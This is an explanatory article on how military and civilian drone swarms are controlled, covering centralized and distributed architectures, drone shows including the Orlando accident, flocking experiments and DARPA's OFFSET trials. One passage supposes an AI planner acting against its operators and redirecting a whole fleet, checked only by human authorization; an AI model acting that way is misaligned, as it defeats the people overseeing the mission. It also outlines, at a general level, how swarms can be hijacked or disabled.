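# Centralized and distributed control of military drone swarms

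## How a drone swarm can be controlled, and what it means to capture one

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another or are directed as a group, rather than being piloted one by one. The vehicles are usually small aircraft but sometimes boats or ground robots. Armed forces hope to use swarms to search large areas, overwhelm air defences and shield ships or convoys. Civilian researchers are working on swarms that could fight wildfires or find missing people.

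The older way to control drones is to assign one pilot to each. Most uncrewed vehicles still worked that way when Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, wrote *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "If you have one pilot per robot, you've defeated the purpose," the researcher Nowzari says in George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026). Nowzari's team wants one or two people to manage hundreds of robots. Human attention limits how many vehicles a person can direct individually. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (2017), Scharre told Margaret Roght that the limit is roughly a single-digit number if each vehicle checks in for its next order, much as a fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not 20. If the person instead gives one task to the whole group, it makes little difference whether the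 group has 50 members or 1,000. In November 2026, the Ukrainian outlet Texty reported in *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once") that Ukrainian troops had begun controlling drones in groups to carry supplies to the front.

Experts disagree about which groups of drones count as swarms. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, require at least three vehicles under one command authority. Experts cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), put the minimum at between two and 40. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, focus more on structure than on numbers. They argue that a true swarm has no single point of failure, which excludes a hundred drones under one operator or a group that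 follows a leader aircraft. They had seen no group that met this standard. Bates heads a company that licenses software for distributed systems, and so has a commercial interest in the distinction. The wider definition is more useful for asking who could redirect a fleet, because it includes the centrally controlled fleets that armed forces actually fly.

### Four models and one valley

*Commanding the Swarm* sorts the ways of controlling a swarm into four models, from the most centralized to the least: centralized control, hierarchical control, coordination by consensus and emergent coordination. The models build on Scharre's longer report, *The Coming Swarm*, which CNAS (2014) had released the previous October.

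To see the differences, suppose 20 drones are searching a valley for a missing walker, and halfway through the operator learns that the walker has crossed a ridge into the next valley.

Under centralized control, the drones send data to a central planner, which gives each of them its own task. All 20 report their position, battery charge and camera findings. The planner divides the valley into 20 strips and assigns one to each drone; when the news arrives, it draws 20 new strips beyond the ridge and sends new orders. The planner can be a station on the ground, which is called ground-station-directed control, or one of the drones, which is the version Ekelhof and Persi Paoli have in mind. They doubt that a group still counts as a swarm if a human operator does the central controller's work. Central planning can produce a good plan quickly, but it requires heavy radio traffic. *Autonomous Navigation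 at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives the example of a 49-drone system whose delays grew in proportion to its size. Central planning was also the usual approach in the United States when Schuety and Will (2018), in their Naval Postgraduate School thesis *The American Way of Swarm*, complained that the frameworks then in development were designed for perfect communication and overloaded the human controller.

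Hierarchical control puts layers of command between the top controller and the individual drones. The 20 drones might form four squads of five, each with a leader. The top controller assigns each leader a quarter of the valley, and the leader splits that quarter among itself and its four followers. Moving the search over the ridge takes four messages from the top controller and 16 from the leaders. No single controller has to reach every drone directly, but each leader can move a quarter of the force.

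In coordination by consensus, the drones agree on an answer among themselves, by voting or by auction, without a planner. In the valley, every drone carries the same list of 20 strips, works out how much flying time and battery each strip would take, and passes bids to the drones within radio range until all of them hold the same list of winners. If a drone fails, the others can bid for its strip. But bidding won't reveal that the walker has crossed the ridge. The next valley has to be added to the list, for instance by the operator, on a channel that every drone hears, or by a drone that has spotted footprints.

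Emergent coordination doesn't need the list either. Each drone reacts only to what is near it, as a starling does in a flock. One rule Scharre suggests for covering an area is to stay neither too close to the other drones nor too far from them. Under that rule, 20 drones released at the mouth of the valley would spread out until they were all suitably spaced. They might not need radio, since they could watch one another or respond to marks left in their surroundings. Nobody could predict which drone would search which slope. To shift the search, the operator would have to change something the drones react to, such as the boundary of the permitted area or the spacing rule itself. Scharre also mentions simulated "pheromones", artificial signals that attract the drones to some places and repel them from others.

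Leader-follower control, in which one or a few vehicles receive the route and the rest steer by them, is not on this list of four because Ekelhof and Persi Paoli class it as a method of coordination. It could in theory be used with any architecture, though designers mostly use it in centralized and hierarchical ones. A swarm is centralized if it has a single leader, even if the followers do their own steering, and hierarchical if it has several leaders that each take orders from above. *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026), a technical survey, similarly counts a leader drone as a possible central controller and describes layered control as producing a leader-follower structure. In the valley, 19 drones could fly abreast of one leader, keeping a set distance from it, so that the leader's route was the entire search plan. Sending the leader a new route would take all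 20 over the ridge. In some of the systems that UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020) describes, the leader also assigns each follower a task, which makes it a central planner in the air.

Real systems mix these models. A swarm may share data by consensus but take its route from a leader. Another may use emergent rules for close-range manoeuvre, while a central program allocates the squads and a person chooses the objective. Calling a swarm "decentralized" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which decision is decentralized.

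### Four kinds of authority

Scharre's models mainly describe how a group of drones divides up its tasks. This is one of several forms of control, and whoever or whatever holds it need not hold the others.

In nearly all military thinking, people set the swarm's mission, however freely the drones move. They decide the aim, the area, the limits on what the drones may do and when to stop. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, traces this view to John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, early theorists of swarming in war. Arquilla and Ronfeldt took inspiration from nature but thought that ants and bees lacked "topsight", a view of the whole, and argued that someone in a military swarm would have to keep it. In the doctrine that followed, commanders state an intention and leave the swarm to carry it out.

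The second power, dividing up the tasks, is the one on which the four models differ. It can be held separately from the first. In *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a design for search and rescue, the operator supplies tasks and the drones allot them by auction, with no central arbiter. Each group keeps its own copy of the task list. If the network splits, each fragment elects a local leader, so drones cut off behind the valley's ridge could carry on alone. The drones can also add tasks they discover themselves, which gives the swarm a little authority over the mission.

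A relay that carries orders and bids can delay or drop them, and it can also alter them if the receivers can't check where a message came from. In a 2026 test in Oklahoma by the American company Shield AI, a single large drone relayed much of the traffic between the ground station and faster attack drones, according to the company's account as reported in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026). The crew loaded a general mission plan before take-off. In flight, Shield AI's Hivemind software recalculated routes and reassigned targets on board, while the large drone circled above and passed updated tasks to the attack drones.

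The last power is the ability to change the software, the keys or the membership. The keys are secret codes a drone uses to tell genuine orders from forged ones. Membership determines which drones' bids and votes the others count. A manufacturer or a maintenance depot that takes no part in the mission may hold these powers, and they are easy to overlook because a swarm can run for hours without anyone using them. They also don't depend on where a swarm falls in Scharre's ordering. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that a swarm is distributed because its algorithm runs separately on every robot. Even so, one team may have written every copy, and one update may replace them all.

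### Retasking, capture and disabling

Retasking means giving deployed vehicles a new mission, target area or rule, as the operator does when sending the 20 drones over the ridge. Capture means that an unauthorised person or program gains the power to direct the vehicles. An intruder who logged in to the planner and sent the same order would have captured the drones, even though they would fly the same route. Disabling stops vehicles from working, or from working together, without giving anyone the power to direct them. A jammer that cut the drones' radio links and left them circling would disable them.

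American law also distinguishes these acts. The statute on the military's counter-drone powers (text on GovInfo) separately lists the powers to disrupt control of a drone, for instance by interfering with its radio signals, to "seize or exercise control" of it, and to disable or destroy it by force.

*Counter-Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to defeat a swarm, most of which either disable or capture it. Destroying the drones with guns, lasers or microwaves disables the swarm, as does jamming their communications until the group "collapses" into uncoordinated individuals. Hijacking captures the swarm, and an attacker could attempt it by feeding the drones false sensor data, planting signals in their surroundings or breaking into their communications. Scharre's example from nature is the ant *Polyergus breviceps*, whose queen enters the colony of a rival species, kills its queen and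 takes her place, so that the colony's workers raise her young.

Trapping is harder to classify. The defender leaves the swarm's coordination intact and exploits it, as Native American hunters did when they drove herds of buffalo over cliffs. The hunters steered the herd without commanding any animal in it, but only by frightening it and only where the ground allowed. Trapping comes closer to capture the more freely the defender can steer the swarm. A defender who can only push it off one hillside has much less control than one who can send it anywhere.

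A swarm can also act against its operator's intent without being captured. Hälterlein points out that emergent behaviour sometimes has this result, because small local changes can have disproportionate effects on the group. This may be as dangerous to people on the ground as a capture, but it gives nobody else the power to direct the swarm.

### The same power in other hands

Commanders want to retask a swarm quickly because targets appear, threats move, drones fail, and a late order may be worthless. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, who work at the German Aerospace Center, make this a main argument for central control. One node can replan and send every unit a consistent update, whereas redirecting a decentralized swarm often means changing the local rules across its members, which is slower. They also want a human commander to be able to understand and override what the machines are doing. Advocates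 of looser swarms also want commanders to be able to send new orders, without which they could not tell a swarm to stop. Enloe, a US Air Force captain, argues in *Designing for Doctrine* for self-reliant drones that fly by simple flocking rules, but still holds that any swarm should remain controllable and re-routable in flight.

Autonomy makes access to a swarm's controls more valuable to an intruder. Scharre observes in *Counter-Swarm* that an enemy has to replicate the stream of control data to take over a remotely piloted aircraft, which is hard to do for one aircraft and much harder for many. A highly autonomous system needs only an instruction and then flies itself, so an enemy who got in might turn it on friendly forces "with a few lines of code". The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) also warns that a hacker could redirect a swarm for malicious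 purposes.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. If the system is already the fleet's planner, it assigns the tasks and does not need to break in. It is limited only by whatever checks other people have over the mission, the messages and the software. Scharre proposes one such check, which is to require human authorization for some functions, above all the use of force. An attacker would then have to imitate the human as well as deceive the machines.

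Backup controllers help a swarm survive the destruction of its controller, but they would not take over from a working controller that follows the wrong person's orders. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich recommend spare command nodes that take over automatically. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms in which, if the controller is lost, the drone with the lowest tail number or the greatest altitude takes over.

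Scharre's other defence is to have no central controller. He wrote in *Commanding the Swarm* that such a swarm "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", although an enemy might cripple or hijack parts of it. A fleet could be impossible to cripple as a whole but still possible to hijack as a whole. Scharre was describing swarms whose members react to their surroundings in line with a commander's intent, so someone still sets the mission. Testing his claim on an actual fleet means finding out who or what holds each of the four kinds of authority, whether the holder of any one of them could redirect every vehicle, and what would prevent it.

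## Drone shows and flocking experiments: directing from the ground or deciding on board

Gábor Vásárhelyi, a researcher in biological physics at Eötvös University in Budapest, has built both swarms directed from the ground and swarms that decide on board. Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew some of the largest outdoor swarms in which no leader or ground station steered the drones. Vásárhelyi also runs CollMot Robotics, which the group founded in 2015 because outsiders were interested in this work. Large-scale demand for leaderless swarms never developed. Customers wanted drone shows, in which hundreds of lit drones form pictures in the night sky, so the company became a show operator and later developed Skybrush, an open-source program for directing shows from the ground. In *Drone swarms*, Vásárhelyi (2026) compares the two approaches and mostly favours the ground station.

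### Flocking without a leader

The group's experiments grew out of models of animal flocks. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) lists three principles from the computer scientist Craig Reynolds: units move apart at short range, match their neighbors' velocity, and obey some constraint on position that keeps the flock together. Flocking rules that work well in an idealized simulation tend to make real drones oscillate, because the drones receive data late, measure their positions inaccurately and take time to brake.

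Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, rewrote the rules to allow for these limits. Each drone calculates its desired velocity by adding several terms. The first keeps it moving in its current direction at the flock's set speed. The second pushes it away from any drone that comes too close. This push is p × (r₀ − r), where r is the distance between the two drones, r₀ is the distance at which the push begins and p is a constant. With r₀ at 20 metres and p at 1 per second, a neighbour 15 metres away adds a velocity of 5 metres per second directed away from that neighbour.

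The group's main change was to make the third term, which matches velocities, depend on braking distance. A drone braking at a rate a can lose a speed of about √(2ad) over a distance d. At 2 metres per second squared, it can lose 8 metres per second in 16 metres, but only 4 metres per second in 4 metres. The rule therefore allows large velocity differences between distant drones but only small ones between close neighbours. When the difference between two drones exceeds the limit for their distance, each corrects its velocity in proportion to the excess.

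A virtual arena keeps the drones together, since the program has no term that pulls them towards one another. Every drone knows the arena's boundary, and the program places imaginary drones along its walls, all flying inwards. A real drone that nears a wall matches velocity with the imaginary one and so turns back. Obstacles work the same way, except that the imaginary drones fly away from the obstacle.

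These rules contain 11 adjustable numbers, too many to tune by hand, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm. It produced 150 generations of 100 candidate settings and scored each candidate on a ten-minute simulated flight. The researchers then adjusted the results for safety, for instance by making the drones repel one another more strongly. Thirty real quadcopters flew with the rules at up to 8 metres per second, in a square arena 200 to 260 metres wide, without hitting one another or the virtual walls.

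The group later flew a flock of 52 drones. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, then gave each of 100 drones its own destination, a harder task because their paths had to cross. Ten times a second, every drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination over Wi-Fi. A drone that detected a collision course dealt with the most urgent threat first, choosing the safe velocity closest to its preferred one, and then checked again for others. The drones flew in two layers within a circle 250 metres across. None collided, although a few pairs came closer than the intended 3 metres, the closest passing at 1.5 metres.

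In simulations with up to 5,000 drones, traffic kept the same average speed as the fleet grew, and the computing load on each drone did not increase. But dangerous encounters increased faster than the number of drones, and a fleet 50 times larger had about 270 times as many.

The drones in these experiments steered themselves, but the researchers had set the boundary and the speed and installed the same program on every drone. In the traffic algorithm, researchers can also give some drones priority over others, but must fix those rankings before take-off. A ground station improved the 100 drones' positioning during the flight, although the algorithm could have worked without it by keeping the drones further apart. Such a flock has no leader for an intruder to seize, but an intruder could move the whole flock by changing the boundary stored on every drone. The rules also assume that every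 drone follows them and does not broadcast false information, and researchers have since exploited this assumption in simulated attacks.

### How a drone show works

A drone show needs almost none of this onboard decision-making. Balázs and colleagues point out that the largest displays, with more than 5,000 drones, follow pre-programmed routes and cannot resolve conflicts in flight, so a drone will not dodge another that strays into its path.

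To prepare a drone show, designers turn the pictures into a route for each drone, and a computer plans the routes so that no two drones are in the same place at the same time. At the site, the crew sets the drones out in a grid and enters the show's centre and the direction it should face into the ground software, which fits the routes to the site. The crew uploads the routes to the drones over Wi-Fi and also sets a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drones must not cross.

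Each drone then has to be in the right place at the right moment. Satellite navigation signals carry accurate time, so the drones can share a clock without communicating with one another. Ordinary satellite positioning is less suitable because it can be wrong by two or three metres. In real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), a ground receiver at a fixed spot measures the error in the signals and radios corrections to the fleet, so the drones can navigate to within centimetres.

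When the fleet is ready, the crew arms the motors and starts a countdown. The drones take off and fly their stored routes while the pilot watches them and the data they send back. The pilot can pause the show and recover the drones, but this takes several steps.

A drone show is directed from a ground station, even though nobody on the ground steers the drones during the performance. Most of the station's control comes from the preparation, because anyone who can change the routes or the show's centre before take-off can redirect every drone at once.

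### One wrong point in Orlando

A holiday drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, went wrong on 21 December 2024. The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi until all 500 appeared on the network, about five minutes before the show. The crew then rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults.

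The rest took off, but not in the even layers the crew expected. As the drones moved towards their first picture, some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience, and a drone struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him.

According to the preliminary report, the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths and had not fully aligned the show's centre. The board later found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the actual launch site, as reported in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026). The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several of those paths crossed during take-off. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show some 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones, leaving two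 with different positions.

The geofence should have been a separate safeguard, but it depended on the same settings as the show. The 7-degree error therefore moved both the show and the fence too close to the audience. The fence's buffer was also 5 metres instead of 1, because the pilot had not updated the laptop after Sky Elements changed its standard 12 days earlier.

Nearly 50 drones fell, five of them apparently into the lake. The pilot let the others finish because pausing the show and recovering them in mid-air seemed more dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later suspended a pilot's licence for multiple safety violations at the show.

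The wrong centre and heading in Orlando were a mistake, but an intruder with access to the laptop could have entered the same values, and the drones would have accepted them. A second person checking the settings independently might have caught either the mistake or the sabotage. According to WDBO, Sky Elements did not formally require such a check at the time. The company has since told the board that a chief pilot or second-in-command must verify the setup before each launch.

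An accident at a British show, involving the same model of drone, began with a fault on board instead. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, gave one of 540 drones a false altitude reading. The drone's software registered a descent and applied thrust, so the drone climbed to 196 metres and left the geofence. Its motors then cut automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres beyond the safety area. The fault sent no other drones off course.

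### Why the ground station won

In *Drone swarms*, Vásárhelyi recalls that the group had "blindly believed" decentralization to be the only future for swarms. Running shows changed that view, partly because of cost. Show companies compete to fly as many drones as possible for as little money as possible. A drone controlled from the ground can be simpler because it does not need to communicate with other drones or make complicated decisions, which saves money on every drone in the fleet.

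Central control is also more predictable. One planner sets all the routes, so the operator knows where each drone should be at any moment and can repeat the flight exactly. The system is easier to test, certify and investigate after a failure because there is only one set of decisions to examine. The planner can also optimize routes and energy use across the whole fleet, which a drone with data only on its own surroundings cannot do.

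The behaviour of a leaderless swarm depends on how its drones interact in the air, so its safety is much harder to guarantee in advance. The drones usually broadcast messages without confirmation that others have received them. Each drone also needs its own emergency procedures, which must be complex enough to replace the corrections a human pilot makes without thinking. Vásárhelyi writes that few operators want to give up the control they are used to having over a drone.

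Vásárhelyi's view of scale has also shifted. The traffic paper, which Vásárhelyi co-wrote, described central planning as less scalable, and the group's web page on the experiment said the limits on its own swarm were "purely financial, not technical". *Drone swarms* instead counts scaling among the hardest problems for leaderless swarms, because larger groups interact in unpredictable ways, and notes that central systems already handle several thousand drones. The traffic simulations partly support both views. Each drone's workload stayed constant as the swarm grew, but the number of dangerous encounters did not stay in proportion to the swarm's size.

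These arguments are strongest for shows. The designers know the whole performance in advance, the sky is clear of obstacles, the drones stay near the ground station, and usually nobody is trying to jam them. A search, by contrast, needs a new plan when its target moves, and Vásárhelyi concedes that central systems adapt more slowly to local changes. Vásárhelyi says that the largest military swarms are centrally controlled too, but the article's detailed evidence comes from civilian work. Vásárhelyi's company also develops show software, although the author's earlier career was a reason to defend distributed control.

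Vásárhelyi accepts that a central system may have a single point of failure and recommends a hybrid. Drones would decide for themselves only where this clearly helps, such as when avoiding last-minute collisions, resolving local conflicts, adapting to one another on cooperative tasks or processing their own sensor data. Everything else would stay under predictable central control.

Onboard collision avoidance would make a fleet safer without making it much harder to redirect. In Orlando, it might have prevented some of the collisions. The drones would still have flown the show 18 metres too close to the crowd, because the ground station would still have set the show's position.

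### Measuring the trade-off

Vásárhelyi argues from experience, but other researchers have run the two approaches on the same tasks. *To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018), an early comparison from Cornell University, used 12 small drones and a cluster of ten servers. The tasks included flying routes and recognizing people, buildings and trees. Under central control, a server went through the list of tasks. For each one, it ruled out drones without the right sensors and chose among the rest by location and battery charge. Under distributed control, each idle drone went through the same list and took the first task it could manage. If two drones chose the same task, it went to the one that claimed it first.

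The server made better choices because it could compare all the drones, and with only 12 of them it was almost as fast as the distributed system. The researchers then simulated swarms of up to 20,000 drones. Their simulator's task times had come within 5% of the real drones'. The server took longer to assign tasks as the swarm grew, and from about 10,000 drones most tasks were delayed for a long time. With 1,000 drones, the distributed system still chose tasks about as quickly as with 12.

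Unreliable radio links shifted the comparison in the server's favour. The team repeatedly cut off 10% of the drones, which also differed in sensors, battery charge and processor speed. The server could detect that a drone had disappeared and give its task to another, but the distributed drones could not. The tasks they completed took 56% longer on average than under central control, and another 18% of tasks were never finished.

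This result counts against drones that work alone more than against distributed control in general. The Cornell drones did not exchange information with their neighbours, and Hu and colleagues suggest that sharing information could narrow the gap. They also thought faster networks and several schedulers working in parallel could make central control practical for large swarms.

Even the distributed version took its tasks from a single list in the cloud, so an intruder who could rewrite that list could have reassigned the whole swarm under either system.

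In a later University of Southampton study, *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) tested a more flexible arrangement. They simulated 25 robots that had to find events in an area 100 metres square and stay to observe them. The events appeared at random but clustered near the middle.

The decentralized robots wandered until they saw an event or met another robot that was observing one, then went to help observe it. In the hierarchical version, a robot that found enough events in one place stopped and became the root of a tree, and robots that came within radio range joined as branches. Once a minute, the root moved its least useful outer member to a better position, and branches that saw no events gradually broke away. The hybrid robots switched between the two methods. A robot that saw only a few events went to observe them itself,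 and started a tree only when the number passed a set threshold.

| Control method | Median wait before a robot observed an event |
|---|---|
| Decentralized | 42.1 seconds |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 seconds |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds |

The hybrid did best because its robots waited for better evidence before forming a tree. The purely hierarchical robots often settled too early, away from the busiest area. Kelly and colleagues also report that the hybrid cut messages to the human operator by 23.1%, which matters if one person is to supervise many robots. The experiment simulated only one task and ignored collisions. It also had no ground station planning for the whole swarm, so it did not test the kind of central control that Vásárhelyi favours.

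The Southampton hybrid also differs from Vásárhelyi's in who controls the group. Its roots are temporary, and each directs only its own tree. At any one time, about 12 of the 25 robots belonged to trees, as did about 33 in a larger swarm of 100. Someone who captured every root could therefore have directly commanded about half of the smaller swarm and a third of the larger one. The other robots took no orders from a root, but they shared reports of events and moved towards the events reported, so false reports might have drawn some of them away too.

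## DARPA's OFFSET trials: one commander and more than 100 vehicles

Between 2017 and 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had two teams build swarms that one person could command in a town. These swarms used real vehicles, whereas the robots in the Southampton study were simulated. The programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), aimed for swarms of 250 small aircraft and ground robots.

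Both teams took their swarms to the final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base with a training town about 300 metres across. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Its system was Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST). Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, put the CCAST fleet at 183 vehicles, made up of 139 drones and 44 ground robots, none costing more than about $3,900. Northrop Grumman built the other system, the Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem (RISE). Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user controlled 174 RISE vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

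In the exercise scenario, an enemy force held the town and was developing a weaponized disease in its buildings. The organizers put up printed tags, which work like QR codes, to represent enemies, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralize" a vehicle that came too close. The vehicle then had to go back and wait for a "medic" to revive it. The swarms had to search the town, find an important target and secure it.

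### Surveying a building with five drones

One of the most common orders was to survey the outside of a building. CCAST used five drones for this. Four inspected the walls with forward-facing cameras, and the fifth inspected the roof with a downward-facing camera.

CCAST's commander wears a virtual reality headset and sees the town as a model on a table. To order surveillance of a building, the commander points a hand controller at it and selects "Surveil" from a menu. The order goes to the swarm dispatcher, a central program that receives position reports from every vehicle. If the commander hasn't chosen specific drones, the dispatcher selects the closest unassigned ones with the right cameras. It sends the drones their instructions through a base station that uses LTE, the technology behind 4G mobile phones.

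The drones work out the rest on board. Each one climbs to a randomly assigned height (between 25 and 50 metres at Fort Campbell) and plans its route by generating many random paths and looking for a clear one. If another vehicle blocks the way, the drone hovers and plans again. At the building, the drones inspecting the walls descend, often to within a few metres of the ground, and report any tags their cameras detect. Each drone then returns to its takeoff point. It also returns without an order if its battery runs low or a tag neutralizes it.

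RISE's operator gives orders from a laptop by drawing symbols on a map with the mouse. Each symbol stands for a tactic, and if the operator draws the one for scanning a building, the software selects the nearest building. A central program called PyC2 splits the tactic into jobs and broadcasts them. Drones reply with bids, which they calculate from their distance to the job, battery charge and condition. PyC2 picks the winning bids and broadcasts the assignments. Each winning drone then flies to its position, using its own camera to avoid obstacles. RISE's tactic for scanning an area from above uses five drones unless the operator changes the setting.

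| Decision | CCAST | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Which building to survey | Commander | Operator |
| Which drones to send | Dispatcher, unless the commander names them | PyC2, after the drones bid |
| Which route to fly | Each drone | Each drone, sometimes with a route suggested by PyC2 |
| How messages travel | Through a base station | From vehicle to vehicle |

RISE's bidding resembles the auctions used in consensus control, but its drones only submit bids, and a central program picks the winners. Taranta and colleagues preferred this because it made clear which drones would take which jobs and required less radio traffic. In both systems, a central station assigned the tasks and the vehicles did their own steering.

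### A base station or a mesh

The two systems differed mainly in how messages travelled. CCAST's vehicles could not exchange messages directly. A drone sent its position through the base station to the dispatcher, which relayed it to the other vehicles. The link required a clear line of sight to the base station, so buildings and trees often blocked it. Taranta and colleagues point out that this increased the risk of collisions, because two neighbouring drones could learn each other's positions only if both were connected to the base station.

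RISE had the same problem at first. Its early versions connected every vehicle to fixed Wi-Fi access points, but the concrete buildings at the training sites created large dead zones. The team also had to survey each site and install equipment before a mission could begin. It therefore switched to a mesh network, in which each vehicle's radio relays messages for the others, so a robot inside a building could reach the operator through robots outside.

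All the radios in the mesh shared the same frequencies. With more than a few dozen vehicles, so many radios transmitted at once that messages were lost and had to be sent again, which made the congestion worse. The team solved this by writing its own messaging software, which let a radio send an order to 200 vehicles as one message instead of 200 separate copies.

CCAST depended heavily on its base station, as its shift on 17 November showed. The team had planned to use 118 physical vehicles, but the LTE network kept failing for the first hour and a half. Every time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and all the vehicles. The team ran a test with two drones and then spent much of the time commanding simulated ones.

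When the team finally launched the physical fleet, the wind was gusting at up to 45 kilometres an hour and some of the older drones began to fall. A separate fault had stopped position data from reaching the commander's display, so the commander could not order the drones home until the data returned a few minutes later. These failures disabled much of the swarm without anyone capturing it.

RISE's mesh had no base station that could fail in this way. If a ground radio stopped working, the vehicles could still exchange messages with one another and with any other radio in range.

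### How many robots one person can run

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once. Taranta and colleagues trace it to the researchers Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. The formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. Suppose a robot can work alone for 9.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of attention. Its fan-out, the number of such robots one operator can control, is (9.5 + 0.5) / 0.5, or 20. The operator can spend half a minute on each robot and return to the first after ten minutes, just as it needs attention again.

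Earlier experiments found that one person could command about eight to 12 robots. The formula assumes that the robots are alike, and it works best if they don't depend on one another. Two robots pushing a box by its corners need far more attention than two robots searching separate streets, because the operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight.

One way to raise the limit is to increase neglect time by making the robots more autonomous. A drone that plans its own route and avoids obstacles can be left alone for longer than one that needs steering.

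The second is to command several robots at once. If an operator spends half a minute ordering five drones to survey a building, and the group can then work alone for 9.5 minutes, the operator can run 20 such groups, or 100 drones, with the attention that 20 individual drones would take. With groups of 50, the total would be 1,000.

Both OFFSET teams let one person direct many vehicles with a few commands. In one mission at Fort Campbell, RISE's operator deployed all the available vehicles with nine tactics, three of which were timers that staggered the launches. CCAST's commander could load a plan prepared in advance and start each phase with a single signal. Adams, who worked on CCAST, told Oregon State University that the commander is like a quarterback in American football, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

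The advantage disappears when the operator has to deal with vehicles one at a time. In one of CCAST's early shifts with both physical and simulated drones, the dispatcher assigned tasks to both kinds. The commander had orders to launch only simulated drones, so had to pick them out individually, knowing a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both commanders later said choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for anything else.

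Another OFFSET project gave every rover the same target map instead of individual tasks. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications*, the user creates this map by drawing on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) explains how robots can follow such a map. Each robot keeps adjusting its movements so that the time the swarm spends in each place matches the map. If the user marks one street as twice as important as another, the swarm should spend about twice as long there.

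Drawing a map for 500 rovers takes no longer than drawing one for five. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes how the user watches the swarm's progress and then draws the next map. No dispatcher divides the work among the rovers, but the user can still move all of them by drawing a map.

### Measuring the commanders' workload

Fan-out measures how an operator's time is divided, but not how hard the work is. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the operator's workload during the Fort Campbell exercise and answered the title's question "Yes!"

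The researchers measured two commanders, both of whom had helped develop CCAST and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The team completed 20 shifts at the exercise, and the researchers collected data on 12 of them. Four of the 12 took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day and used only simulated vehicles. The other eight took place at the training town. In the last of those eight, the two commanders shared the swarm, and the researchers measured only one of them.

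During each shift, the commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, a program used these data to estimate the commander's mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. It combined these estimates with one for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score of 60 or more as overload.

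The commanders were overloaded in 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. This happened in eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during the radio failures of 17 November.

The share of estimates showing overload was highest the day before, when DARPA had invited visitors and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. It was 16% while the visitors watched and 5% after they left. The 16% figure better reflects the strain of running a busy swarm than the overall figure, which also includes periods when the commanders were waiting for vehicles or radio links to work.

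These figures are uncertain because much of the data was missing. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. They expected vision to be one of the main sources of workload, but a fixed average cannot show when a commander has too much to look at. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the valid ones. Speech data was also missing from several shifts.

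Other errors probably made the estimates too high. The program estimated physical workload partly from heart rate and breathing, which also rise with stress. On the day of the visitors, it sometimes estimated heavy physical work when the commander was not moving much. The commanders rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the program's estimates averaged 47. One rating was due during the radio failures, when the estimated workload was high, but the researchers were distracted and did not collect it.

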